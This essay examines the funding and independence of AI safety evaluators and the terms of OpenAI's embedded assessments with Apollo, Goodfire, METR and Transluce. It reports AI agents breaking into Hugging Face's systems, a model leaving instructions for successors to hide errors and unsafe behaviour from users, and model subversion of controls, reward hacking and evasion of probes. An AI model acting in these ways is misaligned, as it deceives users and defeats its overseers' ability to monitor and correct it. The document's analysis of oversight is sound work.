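An interpretability company's main weakness as an assessor is that it would like to sell to the developers it assesses. Selling to several developers reduces its dependence on any one. If Goodfire had five equally large customers, losing one would cost it 20% of its revenue. But a damaging public report on one developer might also deter the other four. And if nobody will pay for a line of research, a company's management must justify continuing it, however useful it might be for safety.

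A nonprofit can do work that no customer wants. Transluce, for example, can investigate an incident that embarrasses a developer and publish free tools for others to check the result. Nobody can buy a nonprofit to end its work. For these reasons, nonprofits are better suited than companies to assessments that the public is supposed to trust.

A nonprofit that refuses money from AI developers may still depend on a few wealthy donors, and in AI safety many of those donors made their money from AI companies. It also relies on developers for access to unreleased models, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to renew that access.

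### Donations from employees of AI companies

Transluce discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and none of it came from the companies themselves.

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire looks small by comparison. It was $1 million, according to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news article from IT之家 that relays a report by the US technology publication The Information. It was also reportedly Anthropic's first direct investment in another startup. If the figure is right, Anthropic provided 2% of the Series A and about 0.5% of all the money Goodfire has raised. Its stake must be below 2%, because Goodfire was worth more than the money it raised in that round.

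The percentages measure different kinds of influence. Anthropic bought its Goodfire shares once and cannot ask for the money back, whereas Transluce needs donations every year. But Anthropic acts as one investor, while its employees decide separately where to donate their own money, and the company can't withdraw their donations. The employees do share an interest in Anthropic's success. If a fall in the value of their shares led them to halve their giving, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue, assuming the same mix of donors as in 2025.

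The 38% figure is also probably a minimum for money connected to AI companies. Transluce counts a donor as a developer employee only if the person worked for a developer when giving. That would exclude someone who left Anthropic with valuable shares and donated a year later, or a foundation whose founder had invested in AI.

Transluce has several rules to limit the effect of these connections:

- No funder may have editorial control over its work or forbid it to study a subject.
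- Transluce does not own shares in AI developers.
- Its staff must report potential conflicts of interest. Anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependent, cannot evaluate that developer's systems.
- When it publishes an evaluation, it must disclose any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either.
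- It may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses this, but had carried out no paid evaluations by 3 November 2026.

These are good rules, but the automatic recusal is narrow. Someone with Anthropic shares could still evaluate OpenAI, a direct competitor, although they would have to report the potential conflict. Under the disclosure rule, readers of a Transluce assessment of OpenAI should learn that OpenAI employees gave 6% of Transluce's 2025 revenue and that employees of a rival gave 32%. A suspicious reader could expect the OpenAI employees' money to make the assessment lenient, or the rival employees' money to make it harsh.

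Transluce's rules are designed to meet AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, and requirement 2.3 is that evaluators publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, signed by more than 200 people, calling on all leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators.

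### Is a nonprofit evaluator independent?

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objected to the word "independent" in that letter. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces links between AI companies, wealthy investors, charities associated with effective altruism, and many of the forum's twelve members. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR who was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce.

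Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI developers and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures". Most people would doubt that putting a charity between the oil companies and the evaluator made the evaluator independent. He also borrows a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less, and he clearly thinks many would.

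The objection is strongest when applied to an organization's whole budget, because recusing one employee doesn't remove the influence of a donor who supports the entire organization. But a map of connections doesn't reveal the direction of any bias. An oil company usually wants to hear that oil is safe, while many donors to AI safety give because they think AI is dangerous, and they may prefer alarming findings. Their funding could also bias an evaluator, but toward alarm rather than reassurance. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity as "crank claims", might well accept that.

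He expected people to object that some investors have moved their AI shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the structure itself weakens public trust, whatever people's intentions. Transluce's policy, last updated 25 days before his essay, partly addresses this concern. It requires staff to report conflicts of interest and discloses donations from current employees of AI developers, but it doesn't cover the wider network of charities and former colleagues that he describes.

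The essay does not propose another source of money. Government contracts are one possibility, and both Apollo and Transluce have worked for public bodies. Governments have their own interests, but they do not usually depend on the share price of the company being examined.

### OpenAI's reported offer for Goodfire

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November, reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while OpenAI's staff tried to understand this and other security breaches. A senior OpenAI executive reportedly suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or forming some other commercial partnership.

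According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay on clean neurons. OpenAI had just lost track of what its agents were doing, so it had reason to want people who might explain them.

Goodfire and OpenAI did not reach a deal. According to an account relayed by IT之家, Goodfire's managers thought they could create more value over time by staying independent and selling to several AI developers. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the articles that repeat it do not independently confirm it. It is unclear whether OpenAI made a formal offer.

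If the reported price is accurate, OpenAI was prepared to pay more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. Investors who had put in $150 million that month would have held shares worth over $600 million. Anthropic would also have profited from its main rival's purchase, but its stake was below 2%, so it would have received less than $100 million from a $5 billion sale.

Goodfire's reported reason for declining was commercial, but it favours independence. Anthropic and Google would be unlikely to let an OpenAI subsidiary inspect their training runs, so Goodfire can sell to all of them only if none of them owns it. This gives its investors a financial reason to keep it neutral. But this protection depends on the price. If Goodfire's prospects got worse, or a buyer offered more, selling could make more financial sense, and being a PBC would not by itself prevent a sale.

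### The assessments at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside an AI developer and examine its internal models and systems.

The case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies is that tests just before a release come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. A model may do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's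 procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs. An evaluator who receives only a finished model can't inspect those procedures.

OpenAI was also under political pressure. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. California had recently sued the company over what its attorney general called a loss of control, citing 80 incidents.

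These are the terms for the three organizations that feature in earlier sections:

| | Apollo | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Monitor training, investigate unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment | Review the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Length | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, from early December |
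| Access | Agreed models and checkpoints, code, training data and results, and approved employees | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, including signals from training | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | Unclear | Unclear | None, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Publication | Two reports | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers | One report, on released models only |
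| OpenAI's right to redact | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

### What Apollo may examine and publish

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people to look for what it calls subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine how its developer aligns or controls it. They want to know whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

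UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during its training, to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. To study such behaviour, Apollo can query intermediate versions of models and examine the rewards and reasoning traces from their training. This lets it look for when the behaviour began, which a test of the finished model wouldn't reveal.

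OpenAI may withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has promised not to withhold data merely because it could make the company look bad. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others.

Apollo can't freely publish what OpenAI employees tell it. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo may report this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo calls these rights to discuss its restrictions "meta-transparency".

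Knowing that OpenAI refused to confirm something helps readers see where the evidence ends. But they still don't know what the engineer said, and the refusal proves little because OpenAI may have an ordinary reason for it.

### What Transluce may examine and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public account of any of the agreements. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. Its staff can use some of their own tools on the available models and ask for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

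OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for redactions. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete report, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version.

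Transluce will have access to at least one model that is otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. This restriction is serious because, as Apollo argues, some of the greatest risks arise while a model is in internal use. If Transluce discovered that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an unreleased model, the public might not find out, though the board committee would.

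### Goodfire's different role

Goodfire is the only one of the three whose published task is mainly interpretability. It plans to use its own platform to monitor the internals of OpenAI's models during training and find problems that ordinary monitoring misses. IT之家 reports that the collaboration focuses on "model forensics", the study of a model's internal computations to explain what it did. Goodfire's researchers should be able to look inside some of the most advanced models in existence for the evidence that Apollo's founders wanted in 2023.

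However, the public may learn the least from this assessment. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, who will use the results to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work continues, but nobody has announced a final public report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in thezvi that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad OpenAI would get more help with interpretability.

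That description seems fair. Helping a developer repair its models is useful, and a developer may be more open with a contractor than with an inspector. But if Goodfire helps fix a training run, it should not also certify the result, since it would be judging its own work. The dispute over training on internal signals makes this separation even more important, because OpenAI would need someone else to check whether a model had learned to evade Goodfire's probes.

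### How far the access fell short

On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar commitment. The agreements announced in November give much less access, and Transluce writes that its own is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could use OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Her comments appear in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Slack access matters because assessors can request a document only if they suspect it exists. An assessor limited to approved files and people is much less likely than an employee to come across a worrying discussion while looking for something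 else.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR came closest to wanting a broad inquiry. OpenAI agreed to let it study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, but acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under negotiation.

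Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had a say in what each assessor could investigate and gave each one different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The objection holds regardless of the lawsuit, because different terms also make the results hard to compare. If Transluce finds a problem that Apollo misses, a reader can't easily tell whether Transluce looked more carefully or had different access.

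Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, replied that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it had chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under assessment. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list.

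The industry had no agreed standard, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published AEF-1 almost a year earlier and its conditions for embedding evaluators in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published its own preferences the same month as four priority areas and seven principles, including time for a developer to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. OpenAI had therefore had two months to compare its terms with the forum's.

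Some limits on assessors are reasonable, because model weights and training methods are valuable to thieves and each additional person with full access increases the risk of a leak. This risk justifies background checks, secure computers, and perhaps the redaction of technical details. It is a much weaker reason to keep assessors out of conversations about safety or to stop them from publishing any results about internal models.

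The programme is still a large improvement on what came before. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI, or about 18 working days in total. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident. Six people from Apollo working full time for four months would put in about 500 working days. They will see only part of the company, but they should have time to read much more of the evidence themselves.

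### The dismissals in October

OpenAI made the programme harder to trust when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. All three had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators.

According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. It is unclear what they allegedly shared, or whether OpenAI had authorised any of it. A company must be able to act when an employee discloses secrets, even to a well-meaning evaluator. But when the employee's job is to help outsiders investigate, it may be hard to tell a leak from proper cooperation.

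The three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Korbak called it an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in their access. He had asked colleagues why the auditors needed to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

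The recently dismissed OpenAI employees are not neutral, and their statements do not settle whether the company was right to dismiss them. However, Transluce's published terms support their main claim about access, so that claim does not depend on their word. Balesni's career also complicates Bak-Coleman's objection to people moving between evaluators and developers. Balesni led evaluations at Apollo when it launched, later worked at OpenAI, and then argued publicly for outsiders to have more access.

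The dismissals could affect the assessments even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An employee who notices something worrying must now decide whether telling an assessor is worth the risk. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on Apollo's approved list. Mowshowitz warned of a chilling effect, which would be hard to measure because assessors would not know what employees had decided not to tell them.

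Clear written protection for employees who speak to assessors in good faith would help. OpenAI has published protocols for employee discussions, and how well these protect staff will matter more after October.

Transluce's six weeks were due to begin in early December 2026 and will last until about mid-January. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow them with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access to models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. Apollo has not given a starting date, but even if its team began on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until mid-March.
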